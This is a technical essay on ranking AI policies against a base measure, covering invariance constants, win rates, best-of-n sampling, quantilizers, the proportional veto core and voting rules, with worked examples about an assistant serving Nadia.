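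This length is closely related to bits of optimisation with simplicity as the base measure. If the shortest program that does as well as the assistant has k bits, the policies that do at least as well have a share of at least 2^(−k), so the assistant has at most k bits of optimisation. The two numbers are close unless a great many longer programs also do as well. For example, if k is 20 and about a million other policies with 40-bit programs do as well, those policies together weigh as much as the simplest one. They double the share and lower the score by one bit.

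### A constant that can decide everything

As with Legg–Hutter intelligence, the length of a policy's shortest program depends on the language, or strictly on the universal Turing machine, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant. This is the *invariance theorem*, and it holds because any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter. If the constant is c bits, switching changes a policy's weight by at most a factor of 2^c before we divide the weights by their total.

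The theorem is useful when the lengths are much larger than the constant. Suppose the simplest policy that serves Nadia as well takes a million bits, and the interpreters take 100 bytes (800 bits). Changing machines then changes the length by less than a tenth of a percent. But a rank of 99% is only 6.6 bits of optimisation, and a change of 800 bits can easily erase that. The theorem also guarantees only that the same constant works for every policy, not that the constant is small.

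A few bits are enough to give one favoured policy almost all the weight. We can build a new universal machine from any existing one so that it carries out the favoured policy if a program starts with 0. If a program starts with seven 1s, the new machine runs the rest of it as the old machine would. The favoured policy now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. All the programs from the old machine are seven bits longer, so together they weigh at most 1/128. After we divide by the total, the favoured policy has more than 98% of the weight.

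The assistant that succeeds 10% of the time ranks below 2% if the favoured policy is to fill in every page correctly, and above 98% if the favoured policy is to get page 1 wrong every time. Both machines are universal, and each needs only seven extra bits to run the old machine's programs.

### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter apply similar constructions to weights on environments instead of policies. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using a simplicity-weighted prior over all the computable environments it might be in. They prove that the choice of machine can distort both AIXI's behaviour and its intelligence score.

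One of the resulting priors, called a dogmatic prior, puts a lot of weight on the environment described earlier, which never gives any reward again once the agent departs from a chosen policy. AIXI then sticks to that policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because an agent that never departs from the policy can't tell this environment from the normal one. In a guessing task, for example, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at one right answer in three, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.

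Another construction makes every policy equally good when only the agent's first m steps count. The new machine scrambles the agent's first m actions in every possible way, so no action leads to more expected reward than any other. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than m bits. They also show that a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, doesn't help, because every policy meets it across all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

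None of these theorems is directly about a base measure, but the machine with the seven 1s shows that the same kind of trick works on policies.

One response is to look for a natural machine and rule out the rest. Markus Müller tried this with a random walk among universal machines, in which steps to machines that are easier to simulate are more likely. The time spent at each machine could have served as its weight if the walk had settled into a stable pattern, but Leike and Hutter report that no such pattern exists. They suggest that their own machines could guide the search as examples of what to exclude. Requiring short interpreters isn't enough to exclude them. With ε at one in a thousand, the dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. An interpreter in the other direction has to include the chosen policy, so it is also short if that policy is simple.

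A second response is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter discuss one such agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. They aren't sure this is a good standard, because the agent has to try things it knows are very probably dangerous, and it can meet the standard by entering a trap where nothing it does matters much. In any case, exploration can't repair a base measure, because it helps an agent find out which environment it is in, and Nadia has no fact to discover about how much weight each policy should get.

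Kosoy replaces the Legg–Hutter score with goal-directed intelligence, which the choice of universal machine can change only by a constant. If no computable policy does as well as a given policy, that policy's score is infinite on every machine, so the constant makes no difference. An assistant that runs on a computer can't reach an infinite score, because its own policy is computable.

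## Can the comparison be drawn from behaviour that would really occur?

Nadia could also compare her assistant with behaviour that would occur in practice. She could have an existing model handle the same call a thousand times, or record how a thousand human receptionists handle it, and count how often the result is worse for her than her assistant's. The base measure is then the distribution that the samples come from. Anyone can also generate the random networks described earlier, but nobody would use them to answer a phone.

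Sampling removes most of the trouble with coordinates. If a model hangs up on 2% of calls, hang-ups get a weight of 2% whether we describe the calls by step probabilities, occupancies or transcripts. If we split hang-ups into polite and rude ones, their weights still add up to 2%.

Comparing against behaviour that would really occur also makes ranks easy to estimate. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit on the error that holds for all possible answers to a question at once. With 100 samples, we can be 95% confident that every estimated rank is within 13.6 percentage points of the true one. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 1.4 points.

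### Ranking a model against itself

In the last stage of training, a language model often learns to give answers that score higher on a reward function while staying close to the model it started as, called the *reference model*. Balashankar and colleagues define an answer's "calibrated reward" as the share of the reference model's answers to the same question that it beats by scoring higher, counting ties as half. The average calibrated reward of the new model's answers is its *win rate*, the probability that one of its answers beats one from the reference model.

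A win rate is an average of the ranks of single answers, not the rank of a whole policy by its expected return. The difference matters when an answer can do great harm. If one answer in a hundred is disastrous, these answers can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, however much harm they do.

Calibrated rewards, like the ranks of policies, stay the same if we double all the rewards or change them in any other way that keeps their order. If a model's answers rarely tie, their ranks among themselves are also evenly spread, with a tenth of the answers in the bottom tenth, and so on. The model's win rate against itself is 50%, however good or bad it is.

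*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this even spread to simplify training. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β controls how closely the new model must resemble the reference model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

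Z is the average of e^(reward/β) over the reference model's answers. It is hard to estimate because a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate the average. For rewards that follow a standard bell curve and a β of 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. If the reward is an answer's rank, however, it is uniform between 0 and 1, and

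Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

With a β of 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The ideal new model is about 10 times as likely as the reference model to give the reference model's best answers, and about 1/2,200 as likely to give its worst. The new model's win rate is 90%. None of these figures depends on how good the reference model was.

In practice, Matrenok and colleagues estimate each rank using between 1 and 20 answers from the reference model. With one answer, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. That is often enough when the training answers come from a stronger model, because those answers beat nearly everything the reference model writes and more samples add little information.

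### A rank of 99% without any training

A model can also reach a high rank by trying several times. In *best-of-n sampling*, it writes n answers and a reward function picks the best. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the chosen answer with one more answer from the same model, the reference. The reference is the best of all n + 1 answers with probability 1/(n + 1), so the chosen answer wins with probability n/(n + 1).

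The best of a model's 99 tries has an expected rank of 99% among the model's own outputs, however poor the model is. If a model can only write bad poems, the best of 99 will still be bad, even though on average it beats 99% of the poems the model would write.

The formula gives an upper limit on the win rate, and ties can push the actual rate below it. Suppose the claims assistant, which gets 10% of claims through, fills in each form 99 times and can tell which attempt is right. It then succeeds about 99.997% of the time. But the reference assistant also succeeds on 10% of claims, and those comparisons are ties. Since a tie counts as half a win, the claims assistant's win rate is only 95%, lower than the bad poet's.

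People can also attack a model by trying repeatedly. Balashankar and colleagues consider an attacker who asks for n answers and keeps the most harmful. If the model's answers rarely tie, the expected rank of that answer is 1/(n + 1), or 1% after 99 tries. So a rank against the reference model depends as much on how the system is used as on the system itself.

A model can keep writing answers until one passes a set threshold, instead of writing a fixed number. If 2% of its answers pass, this takes 50 tries on average. The result is a random pick from its best 2%, with an expected rank of 99%.

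### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had earlier proposed picking at random from the top of a distribution to make powerful AI systems safer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and may cause a crash if its goal doesn't mention crashes. Taylor's *quantilizer* instead starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, sorts them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top share q.

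This limits the harm from anything the goal leaves out. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each action at most ten times as likely as in the original distribution. So if ordinary receptionists cause an average of £1 of unforeseen damage a day, the quantilizer causes an average of at most £10. With q = 0.01, the limit is £100. Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same limit on expected damage achieves a higher expected utility.

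For a quantilizer, then, a higher rank means a weaker limit on harm. Its expected rank is 1 − q/2, so going from 95% to 99.5% means reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01, which multiplies the limit on harm by ten. A company that advertises how far its system ranks above the reference model is also disclosing how far the reference model's safety record may no longer apply.

MIRI points out that the protection depends on the distribution. If ordinary behaviour already causes serious harm, a limit of ten times that harm offers little protection. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people writing down a goal may forget to mention some failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. The limit also weakens when choices repeat. If a disaster requires ten bad choices in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make it up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

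### Common ground and the right to block

When people disagree, the reference distribution can affect who gets their way. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies this for AI systems that write a statement on behalf of a group. Its main example is the Habermas machine, which turns members' opinions into possible joint statements. In each of four rounds, a language model writes 16 candidates, and the Schulze rule, a voting method based on head-to-head comparisons, picks one using predictions of how each member would rank them. The members themselves then rank the four winners.

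Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule can let a slight majority override everybody else. They prefer the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group of voters can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough set of other statements to it, and a larger group needs a smaller set. If T is the group's share of the voters and S is the share of statements that all its members prefer, the group can block when

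S > 1 − T + ε.

The core consists of the statements that no group can block. When ε is 0, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the other statements to it. A larger ε makes blocking harder. A statement's "critical ε" is the smallest ε at which no group can block it, and a lower value means better common ground. The critical ε equals the amount by which the largest T + S of any group exceeds 1, or zero if no group's T + S exceeds 1.

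If there are finitely many statements and all have equal weight, S is the number of preferred statements. A language model can produce infinitely many statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure S by the probability that the model produces a preferred one.

The core at ε = 0 guarantees a single voter a rank of at least 1/n, counting ties in the statement's favour, which is only 1% with a hundred voters. Groups of voters with shared objections get a stronger guarantee. For any positive ε, the core is non-empty for every distribution, and the model produces a statement from it with probability at least ε. At ε = 0 the core can be empty, for example if the statements form an endless series and every voter prefers each one to the one before it.

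To find a statement in the core, Chooi and colleagues draw a sample of statements, then repeatedly pick a random voter and delete that voter's least favourite until one is left. The necessary sample size doesn't depend on the number of voters. For an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a sample size of about 10,800 statements, although far fewer may be enough in practice.

### Who can block an insult?

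Chooi and colleagues show how the distribution protects people with the example of a language model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. If every member of the minority prefers all the neutral summaries to the insults, S is 99%, so any minority above 1% of the voters can block the insults (leaving out ε). Under the Schulze rule, an insult could win if a slight majority liked it. That rule ignores the number of exact duplicates, so 99 neutral summaries count for no more than one if every voter sees them as interchangeable.

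The same rule gives a very different result if the model insults the minority 60% of the time. Blocking the insults then takes more than 60% of the voters, and a 51% majority that likes the insults can block every neutral summary. The rule protected the minority in the earlier case only because the model usually didn't insult it.

An even simpler case has two options, with half the voters preferring each. Let ε be 0.01. If the model produces the first option 52% of the time, its supporters can block the second, because 52% is more than 51%. If the model produces it 48% of the time, the other half can block it instead. A shift of four points in the model's habits reverses the result, with no change in anybody's opinion. (In the paper's version, the options have probabilities 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. By its own strict definition, neither half can block at exactly those odds, but any larger gap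 fixes the example.)

Chooi and colleagues use this case to prove that no method can always find the core with many fewer samples than theirs, because telling 52% from 48% takes many samples. The case also shows how much the outcome depends on the distribution. With two options and ε at 0, an option wins if its share of the voters and its share of the model's output add up to more than 100%. An option that only 10% of voters want therefore wins if the model writes it 91% of the time.

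### Does neutrality mean a uniform distribution?

Voting rules usually satisfy *neutrality*, which means renaming the options doesn't change which one wins. Chooi and colleagues argue that a neutral rule must implicitly give every option the same weight, and that with infinitely many options it must use the uniform distribution.

Even with finitely many options, this is true only if we fix the weights before anybody votes. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies versions of the veto core in which an option's weight depends on how many voters put it among their top k choices. If we swap the names of two options, their votes and weights swap too, so the rule is neutral even though the weights are unequal.

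With equal weights, the veto core gives minorities the strongest protection from the options they like least. If only first choices count, this protection disappears, but the result is better for the voters as a whole. Kizilkaya and Kempe measure the overall result by placing voters and candidates on a map and comparing the winner's total distance from the voters with the smallest possible total. The winner's total is at most 3 times the smallest with first-choice weights, but can be up to 19 times the smallest with equal weights and ten candidates.

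Neutrality can't pick out the uniform distribution on a continuum, because no distribution that gives weight to the whole range stays the same under every renaming, as the earlier example of replacing p with p² showed.

A uniform distribution depends on the coordinate we choose. Suppose a town is choosing a speed limit between 20 and 60 km/h. Sixty percent of the voters want it as low as possible and 40% want it as high as possible. If possible limits are uniform in speed, the first group can block everything above 36 km/h and the second can block everything below it, so the limit is 36 km/h. We could equally well describe a limit by the time it takes to drive a kilometre, which runs from one minute to three. If possible limits are uniform in time, the only limit neither group can block is 2.2 minutes per kilometre, or about 27 km/h.

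Later work on the veto core also has to choose a coordinate. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) counts options on a finite list equally and uses volume for options that fill a many-sided solid. Even with these rules, a town that measures its options by speed will get a different limit from one that measures them by time. Written statements have no obvious scale. If all strings of a thousand letters counted equally, nearly all the options would be gibberish, and any readable statement would rank near 100%.

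### Options that somebody wants

Chooi and colleagues also doubt that the uniform distribution is always appropriate. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 of 100 voters like only 0 while the other likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives zero weight to both 0 and 1, the only options anyone wants.

The outcome depends on how ties are treated. If voters are indifferent between all the numbers they don't like, nobody can block anything, even 0.5, which no one wants. If we break the ties so that 0 is the lone voter's last choice, that voter prefers almost the whole distribution to 0 and can block it alone. The Borda rule has a similar problem. If ranks don't count tied numbers, 0 wins with a total of 99, but if they do, every number gets 100.

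This example depends on a sudden jump in preference, since a voter who loves 0 has no interest in 0.001. Expected returns don't jump like this, because a small enough change in a policy's occupancies changes the return only slightly. The problem is more realistic for written statements, where changing one word can ruin a sentence.

One remedy is to give more weight to options that people value more. Chooi and colleagues suggest scaling each voter's utilities to add up to 1 and using the average over voters as an option's weight:

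μ(m) = (u₁(m) + … + uₙ(m))/n.

In the example, option 0 gets 99% of the weight and option 1 gets 1%. The 99 voters can then block everything except option 0, which the lone voter can't block. More generally, if the share of voters who rank an option first and that option's share of total utility add up to more than 1 + ε, that option is the only one in the core.

This result requires letting a voter put positive weight on a single number, which the paper's formula for a continuum doesn't permit. The formula requires utilities between 0 and 1 whose integral is 1. On an interval of length 1, utilities meet both conditions only if almost every option has utility 1, which makes the weighting uniform again. An integral also needs a coordinate, so even with a corrected formula we would have to choose between speed and time.

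The proposal also loses part of the appeal of ranks, because adding a constant to all of a voter's utilities now changes how their weight is divided. If Ana values Thai food at 1 and Greek food at 0, all of her weight goes to Thai. If she describes the same preference as 2 and 1, Thai gets two thirds. Multiplying all of her utilities by ten still makes no difference, because the scaling cancels it.

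*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) addresses another problem with weighting options by popularity, first noticed by Kizilkaya and Kempe. If only first choices count, an option that nobody ranks first has no weight, so it can't help anyone block a worse one. An option can then tie for the win even though every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Rossi fixes this by adding a small weight to every option. Samples from a model have the same weakness. If everyone would prefer an answer that the model never gives, that answer can't lower the rank of any answer the model does give.

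Equal weights also have a problem, because proportional blocking can eliminate every popular option. Suppose ten people rank eleven options. Each person has a different least favourite among the first ten, and everyone ranks the eleventh second from last. Each person approves of the other nine. Nine people then approve of each of the first ten options, but the remaining person can block it. That leaves only the eleventh option, which nobody approves of. Dong and colleagues describe a case of this kind and propose the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of it.

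### The experiment with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested several ways of choosing a statement on six political topics, including abortion and trust in institutions. In each run, they took 100 voters from a set of fictional personas based on US census data. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote one statement from each persona's point of view and ranked all 100 statements for each persona. The reference distribution gave each statement a weight of 1%.

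When the researchers asked the model to score the statements, the resulting ranking was often close to the reverse of the order in which it had read them. The rankings were more sensible when the model repeatedly picked the ten best and ten worst of the remaining statements.

The researchers gave the voting rules only 20 of the 100 voters and 20 of the 100 statements, then measured the chosen statement's critical ε against all 100 of each. They drew 40 such samples per topic. On abortion, the average critical ε was 0.0008 for a rule that picks from the sample's veto core, 0.0075 for the Borda rule, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule, and 0.0865 for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, which averaged 0.0609. Twenty voters and twenty statements were therefore enough to find common ground here, although the theory calls for thousands.

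The study also had a GPT model write new statements, giving it different amounts of information about the voters. It then repeated the test with only conservative voters. The table gives the average critical ε for abortion.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto core of the sample | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, also shown 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
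| GPT, also shown the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, also shown the 20 personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

A critical ε of 0.2775 is very high. It could mean, for example, that 70% of voters agree that about 58% of the statements are better. A model that seems good at finding common ground in a mixed group can therefore do worse than chance for a group that leans strongly one way.

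The conservative voters also supplied the statements in their reference distribution, so the comparison changes the voters and the distribution together, and we can't tell how much of the increase comes from each. Chooi and colleagues tried other ways of generating the statements, such as giving the model only the topic, or letting each persona read the other statements first. They kept the original method partly because it made the voting rules easier to tell apart. That is a sensible reason for an experiment, but it wouldn't persuade a voter who did badly under the resulting distribution.

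### Who chooses the reference?

Chooi and colleagues say the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a language model before its final training, which may be more politically moderate, or a model trained specifically to be neutral. They also suggest picking a random voter and generating a statement from that person's point of view, which is the method they use in the experiment.

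Drawing the comparison policies from voters' first choices can remove the protection for minorities. In the speed limit example, suppose each limit drawn is the first choice of a randomly picked voter. Then 20 km/h has 60% of the weight and 60 km/h has 40%. The majority can block every limit above 20 km/h, but the minority can't block any. The compromise at 36 km/h existed only because the distribution included many limits that were nobody's first choice.

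A developer who chooses the reference can influence the result more easily by picking a weak one. Suppose Nadia values answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Company A's reference model gives answers spread evenly between 0 and 20, and Company B's between 60 and 100. A uses best-of-99 sampling and B uses best-of-3.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the reference model's answers | 10 | 80 |
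| Expected rank after sampling | 99% | 75% |
| Average value of the chosen answers | 19.8 | 90 |

Even if neither company cheats, Company A can truthfully advertise the higher rank while giving Nadia far worse answers. Developers commonly compare a newly trained model with the one it started as, which makes sense for measuring what the training added. But such a rank measures improvement, so Nadia can't tell from it how good the starting model was.

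The models that Matrenok and colleagues trained show why an outside comparison helps. Before this training, their Llama and Mistral models would each have had a win rate of 50% against itself. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed outside model, the training raised the Llama model's length-adjusted score from 18.1% to 50.6% and the Mistral model's from 27.6% to 44.4%. On programming problems, which the researchers could score without a reference model by counting the tests the code passed, the Llama model went from 20.9% to 32.7%.

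A regulator could require every company to use the same reference, so that none could choose a convenient one. But as AI systems improve, more of them would beat that reference nearly every time, and their ranks would bunch up near 100%. Replacing it with a stronger model would lower all the ranks at once, even though no system had changed. And a reference that is strong on average may still serve some people badly, so that almost any assistant would rank high for them.

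For Nadia, the most useful reference may be whatever would answer her phone if she didn't have the assistant. The win rate would then measure how often she is better off with the assistant, which she has reason to care about. It still wouldn't measure whether the service is good. If her old answering machine loses half her calls and the assistant loses a third, independently of each other, the assistant does better on 33% of calls and worse on 17%, but she still misses a third of her calls.

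## Does a high rank mean that the person is well served?

Even if everybody accepts the same base measure, a rank shows only what share of the policies is worse, not how much worse. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 possible policies, all weighted equally. For Nadia, 990 of them are worth 0, nine are worth 10 and one is worth 100. A policy worth 10 beats 99% of the others, but it gives her only a tenth of what she could have had.

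Now suppose that one behaviour is worth 0 and the other 999 are evenly spaced from 95 to 100. The behaviour worth 95 beats only one other, so its rank is 0.1%, but it gives her 95% of the best possible value.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* has an example with three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. The order alone doesn't show that the first two are almost equally good and the third is far worse. If the options count equally, their ranks are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so giving one dollar less lowers the rank as much as bombing a school instead of giving $4,999.

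### How little a high rank can guarantee

These lists are invented, but ranking policies by volume in the occupancy polytope can give equally extreme results. Suppose an assistant orders lunch from one of 101 restaurants, so the polytope has 100 dimensions. Ana has one favourite and no preference among the rest. For her, a policy that orders from her favourite 4.5% of the time beats 99% of all policies. Ben dislikes one restaurant and has no preference among the others. For him, a policy that avoids it 95% of the time beats only 0.6% of policies.

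There is a limit to how far rank and value can come apart. Define a policy's *position* as the place of its return between the person's worst and best possible returns:

position = (J(π) − J(worst)) / (J(best) − J(worst)).

If a policy has position p and the polytope has d dimensions, then

pᵈ ≤ rank ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

The upper limit comes from moving the occupancies of every policy in the polytope a fraction p of the way towards those of the person's best policy. Returns are linear in the occupancies, so each new policy has a position of at least p. The new policies form a copy of the polytope scaled by 1 − p, which has (1 − p)ᵈ of the original volume, so at least that share of all policies is at least as good as the AI's. Moving every policy towards the worst one gives the lower limit in the same way. Ana's rank equals the upper limit, and Ben's equals the lower one.

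The upper limit means that a policy with b bits of optimisation has a position of at least 1 − 2^(−b/d), where d is the number of dimensions. To guarantee a position of one half, we need one bit per dimension. The warehouse problem has 1,215 dimensions, since a policy has five free choices in each of 243 states. A rank of 99% is only 6.6 bits, which guarantees a position of about 0.4%. The true position may be much higher, but we can't tell from the rank.

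Alamdari and colleagues point out that the distribution of returns over the polytope always has a single peak. A policy therefore gains rank fastest when its return is near the peak. At higher returns, a large improvement for the person may hardly change the policy's rank.

### Measures that need no base measure

We don't need to weight the policies to calculate a policy's position, its *shortfall* (the best possible return minus the policy's own), or its gain over a named default. Here are all four measures for the two lists, with "do nothing", worth 0, as the default.

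| | Worth 10 in the first list | Worth 95 in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 99% | 0.1% |
| Position | 10% | 95% |
| Shortfall | 90 | 5 |
| Gain over doing nothing | 10 | 95 |

Adding a constant to all of Nadia's rewards changes none of these figures. Multiplying her rewards by ten leaves rank and position the same but makes the shortfall and the gain ten times as large. The shortfall and the gain are therefore most useful when the unit of reward means something outside the reward function, such as money or minutes saved.

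A position also describes a choice between a policy and a lottery. On Nadia's phone, taking a message from everybody earns 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, so its position is 0.67. She would be indifferent between that policy and a lottery with a 67% chance of her best policy and a 33% chance of her worst. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, use differences on this scale to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

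When several people share an AI, we could add up their positions instead of their ranks. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that this is the only rule that meets a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by combining standard conditions on choice under uncertainty with a requirement that two options count as equally good when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and nobody else cares.

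They accept that their rule rests on an ethical judgement, because it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ. It gives everyone a scale from 0 to 1, whether they have a great deal at stake or very little. Ranks have the same limitation because they also leave out how much each person has at stake.

Position depends heavily on the best and worst policies. If Nadia's assistant can also insult callers, which she values at −5 per call, her worst possible return falls to −10 and the position of taking a message from everybody rises from 67% to 87.5%. If she values an insult at −100, the position rises to 99%. The rank is 75% in both cases, because rank doesn't depend on how bad the worst policies are.

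Adding up people's positions, which run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, can be unfair. Suppose Ana values Thai food at 1 and Greek food at 0, and Ben values them the other way round. The assistant could also order a peanut dish, which Ana values at −1 and Ben, who is allergic to peanuts, values at −98. For Ana, Thai food has position 1 and Greek food 0.5. For Ben, Greek food has position 1 and Thai food 0.99. Thai food wins by 1.99 to 1.5, although nobody would order the peanut dish and the other two would tie without it. Ben's allergy has left him with almost no influence over the choice between Thai and Greek food. If we add ranks instead, with the three dishes counting equally, Thai and Greek food still tie.

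*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects the earlier ways of putting people's utilities on a common scale. It argues that equalizing the variances of their utilities, as MacAskill and colleagues do for moral theories, is the most plausible way to give people an equal say. But this method again requires a base measure.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a way to make the number of bits reflect how much outcomes differ in value. Each outcome's value is measured from the worst outcome, and the score is based on the share of expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the first list, all the value comes from behaviours worth 10 or more, so a behaviour worth 10 scores 0 bits. The best behaviour supplies 100 of the total 190, so it scores 0.93 bits.

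The post abandons the measure because it is too sensitive to the worst outcome. By the post's own definition, adding a made-up terrible outcome that never happens would move the score towards the ordinary number of bits, not towards zero as the post claims. If we add an outcome worth minus a billion, all 1,000 behaviours are almost equally far above the worst, and the two scores become 6.6 and 10. The measure is still too sensitive, since one imaginary disaster is enough to make it depend almost entirely on rank.

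A person's gain over a default depends on which default we choose. With several people, we can choose the policy that has the largest product of their gains. The units of each person's rewards then don't affect the choice, because doubling Ana's rewards doubles the product for every policy, and the same policy still comes first. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison* includes among the ways to put utilities on a common scale.

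Suppose the default is no lunch, and the assistant orders Thai food with probability p and Greek food otherwise. If missing lunch is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, the product of their gains over the default is p(1 − p), which is largest when each gets their favourite half the time. If missing lunch is worth −1 to Ana, the product is (1 + p)(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0. Ben then gets Greek food every day because Ana would mind missing lunch more than he would.

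### Thresholds, tasks and groups

Ranking policies never changes which one is best for a single person, but rank can do harm when people use it to set a standard, compare different tasks or decide between people.

A rule that requires a rank of at least 99% would accept the behaviour worth 10 in the first list. In the second list, it would reject a behaviour worth 99.9, because a rank of 99% there requires a value of about 99.95.

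Ranks are also appealing as a common scale for different tasks, which is why Dabney wanted a percentile. Suppose Nadia uses an assistant for two tasks that matter equally to her. The first task has the possibilities in the first list, and the second has those in the second list.

| | Value on first task | Value on second task | Total value | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 100 | 95 | 195 | 50% |
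| Assistant Q | 10 | 97.5 | 107.5 | 74.5% |

Assistant Q has the higher average rank, although it gives Nadia only slightly more than half as much as the other assistant does. Its rank is less than one percentage point lower on the first task, where it gives her 10 instead of 100, and 50 points higher on the second, where it gives her 97.5 instead of 95.

The same numbers can describe two people who share one assistant, with Ana getting the first column of values and Ben the second. Adding their ranks favours Q, although switching from P to Q takes Ana from her best possible result to a tenth of it and improves Ben's position only from 95% to 97.5%. Adding their positions instead favours P.

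### An option that nobody would choose

Adding up ranks across people also means that an unwanted option can determine which of two others wins. Suppose Ana prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x. Under the Borda count, x and y tie with one point each. Now add a third option, z, which neither of them likes best.

| Ana's order | Ben's order | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
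| x, z, y | y, x, z | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| x, y, z | y, z, x | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option x wins in the first row and y wins in the second, although Ana prefers x to y in both and Ben prefers y to x in both. With larger groups, a third option can even overturn a majority. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example in which 55% of the voters prefer y to x, but x wins because the other 45% rank z between x and y.

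Maskin thinks this is a good feature. If Ana ranks z between x and y, that is some evidence that she sees a large gap between x and y. Suppose her values for the three are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The average gap is then 1/4 between neighbours in her ranking and 1/2 between her first and last choices, and gaps in Borda points have the same 1:2 ratio.

Maskin proves that among rules that meet several ordinary conditions, the Borda count is the only one in which the group's order of options x and y depends only on each person's order of the two and the number of options between them.

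The inference about gaps requires the options to be *exchangeable*, which means that before seeing anyone's ranking, we have no reason to expect different things of different options. Maskin justifies this by saying that a society may adopt a voting rule long before it knows what the options will be. That is reasonable for a constitution, but less so for a known task. On the claims form, we know in advance that two policies that differ only on pages they never reach are equally good. We would learn nothing about how strongly Nadia prefers x to y from finding thousands of such policies between them.

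A lunch order illustrates Nehring's objection that near-copies make the Borda count unreliable. Suppose ten people share the assistant, and nine of them prefer Greek food to Thai. Somebody then adds nine options to the list, each the same Thai meal delivered slightly late. Everyone prefers the on-time Thai meal to the late ones, and the Thai enthusiast prefers even a late Thai meal to the Greek one. The on-time Thai meal now gets 10 points from the enthusiast and 9 from each of the others, for a total of 91. The Greek meal gets 0 from the enthusiast and 10 from each of the others, for a total of 90.

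Adding enough inferior copies of an option can make the Borda count overturn any majority short of unanimity. A measure over the options, like the one MacAskill adopted for this purpose, can limit this effect, but somebody has to decide which options are versions of the same thing.

Nehring's solution is to weight each option by the share of people who rank it first. The late meals then have no weight, the Thai meal has 0.1 and the Greek meal 0.9. An option's score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to the favourite of another randomly chosen person, with ties counting as half. The Greek meal scores 0.54 and the Thai meal 0.14. In the example with x, y and z, z has no weight, so x and y tie again in both rows.

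This is the only weighting that meets two conditions. First, an option gets no weight if everybody prefers the same alternative to it. Second, when two groups merge, the new weights are the average of the old ones, in proportion to the groups' sizes.

The drawback is that an option can lose because people come to like it more. Suppose 51 people rank Thai food first, Greek second and Indian third. Another 25 rank Greek first, Indian second and Thai third, and 24 rank Indian first, Greek second and Thai third. Greek food beats Thai food by 0.557 to 0.505. If the 24 people now move Greek food to the top of their lists, Indian food loses its weight because nobody ranks it first, and Thai food beats Greek food by 0.505 to 0.495.

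Nehring doesn't consider this a serious fault, because when people's favourites change, what the options should be compared with changes too. That seems defensible for choosing lunch, but the weighting can't measure how well an AI serves one person. If Nadia is the only stakeholder, all the weight falls on her best policy, so no other policy beats any policy that has weight.

Using positions instead of ranks wouldn't remove the dependence on other options, as the peanut example showed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any way of scaling utilities that avoids this dependence must either let one person decide everything or sometimes pick an option when another is better for everyone. Dhillon and Mertens argue that we should expect this, because if we can't compare two people's utilities directly, we can judge how strongly each prefers x to y only from how they compare x and y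 with something else.

### What belongs in the feasible set?

Adding a single insult to the list of actions raised the ranks of the assistant's other policies. With ten different insults for each kind of call, each worth −5 to Nadia, there are 169 policies, of which 160 include an insult. The nine original policies all beat those 160, so even the worst of the nine, which hangs up on known callers and puts strangers through, ranks at 94.7%.

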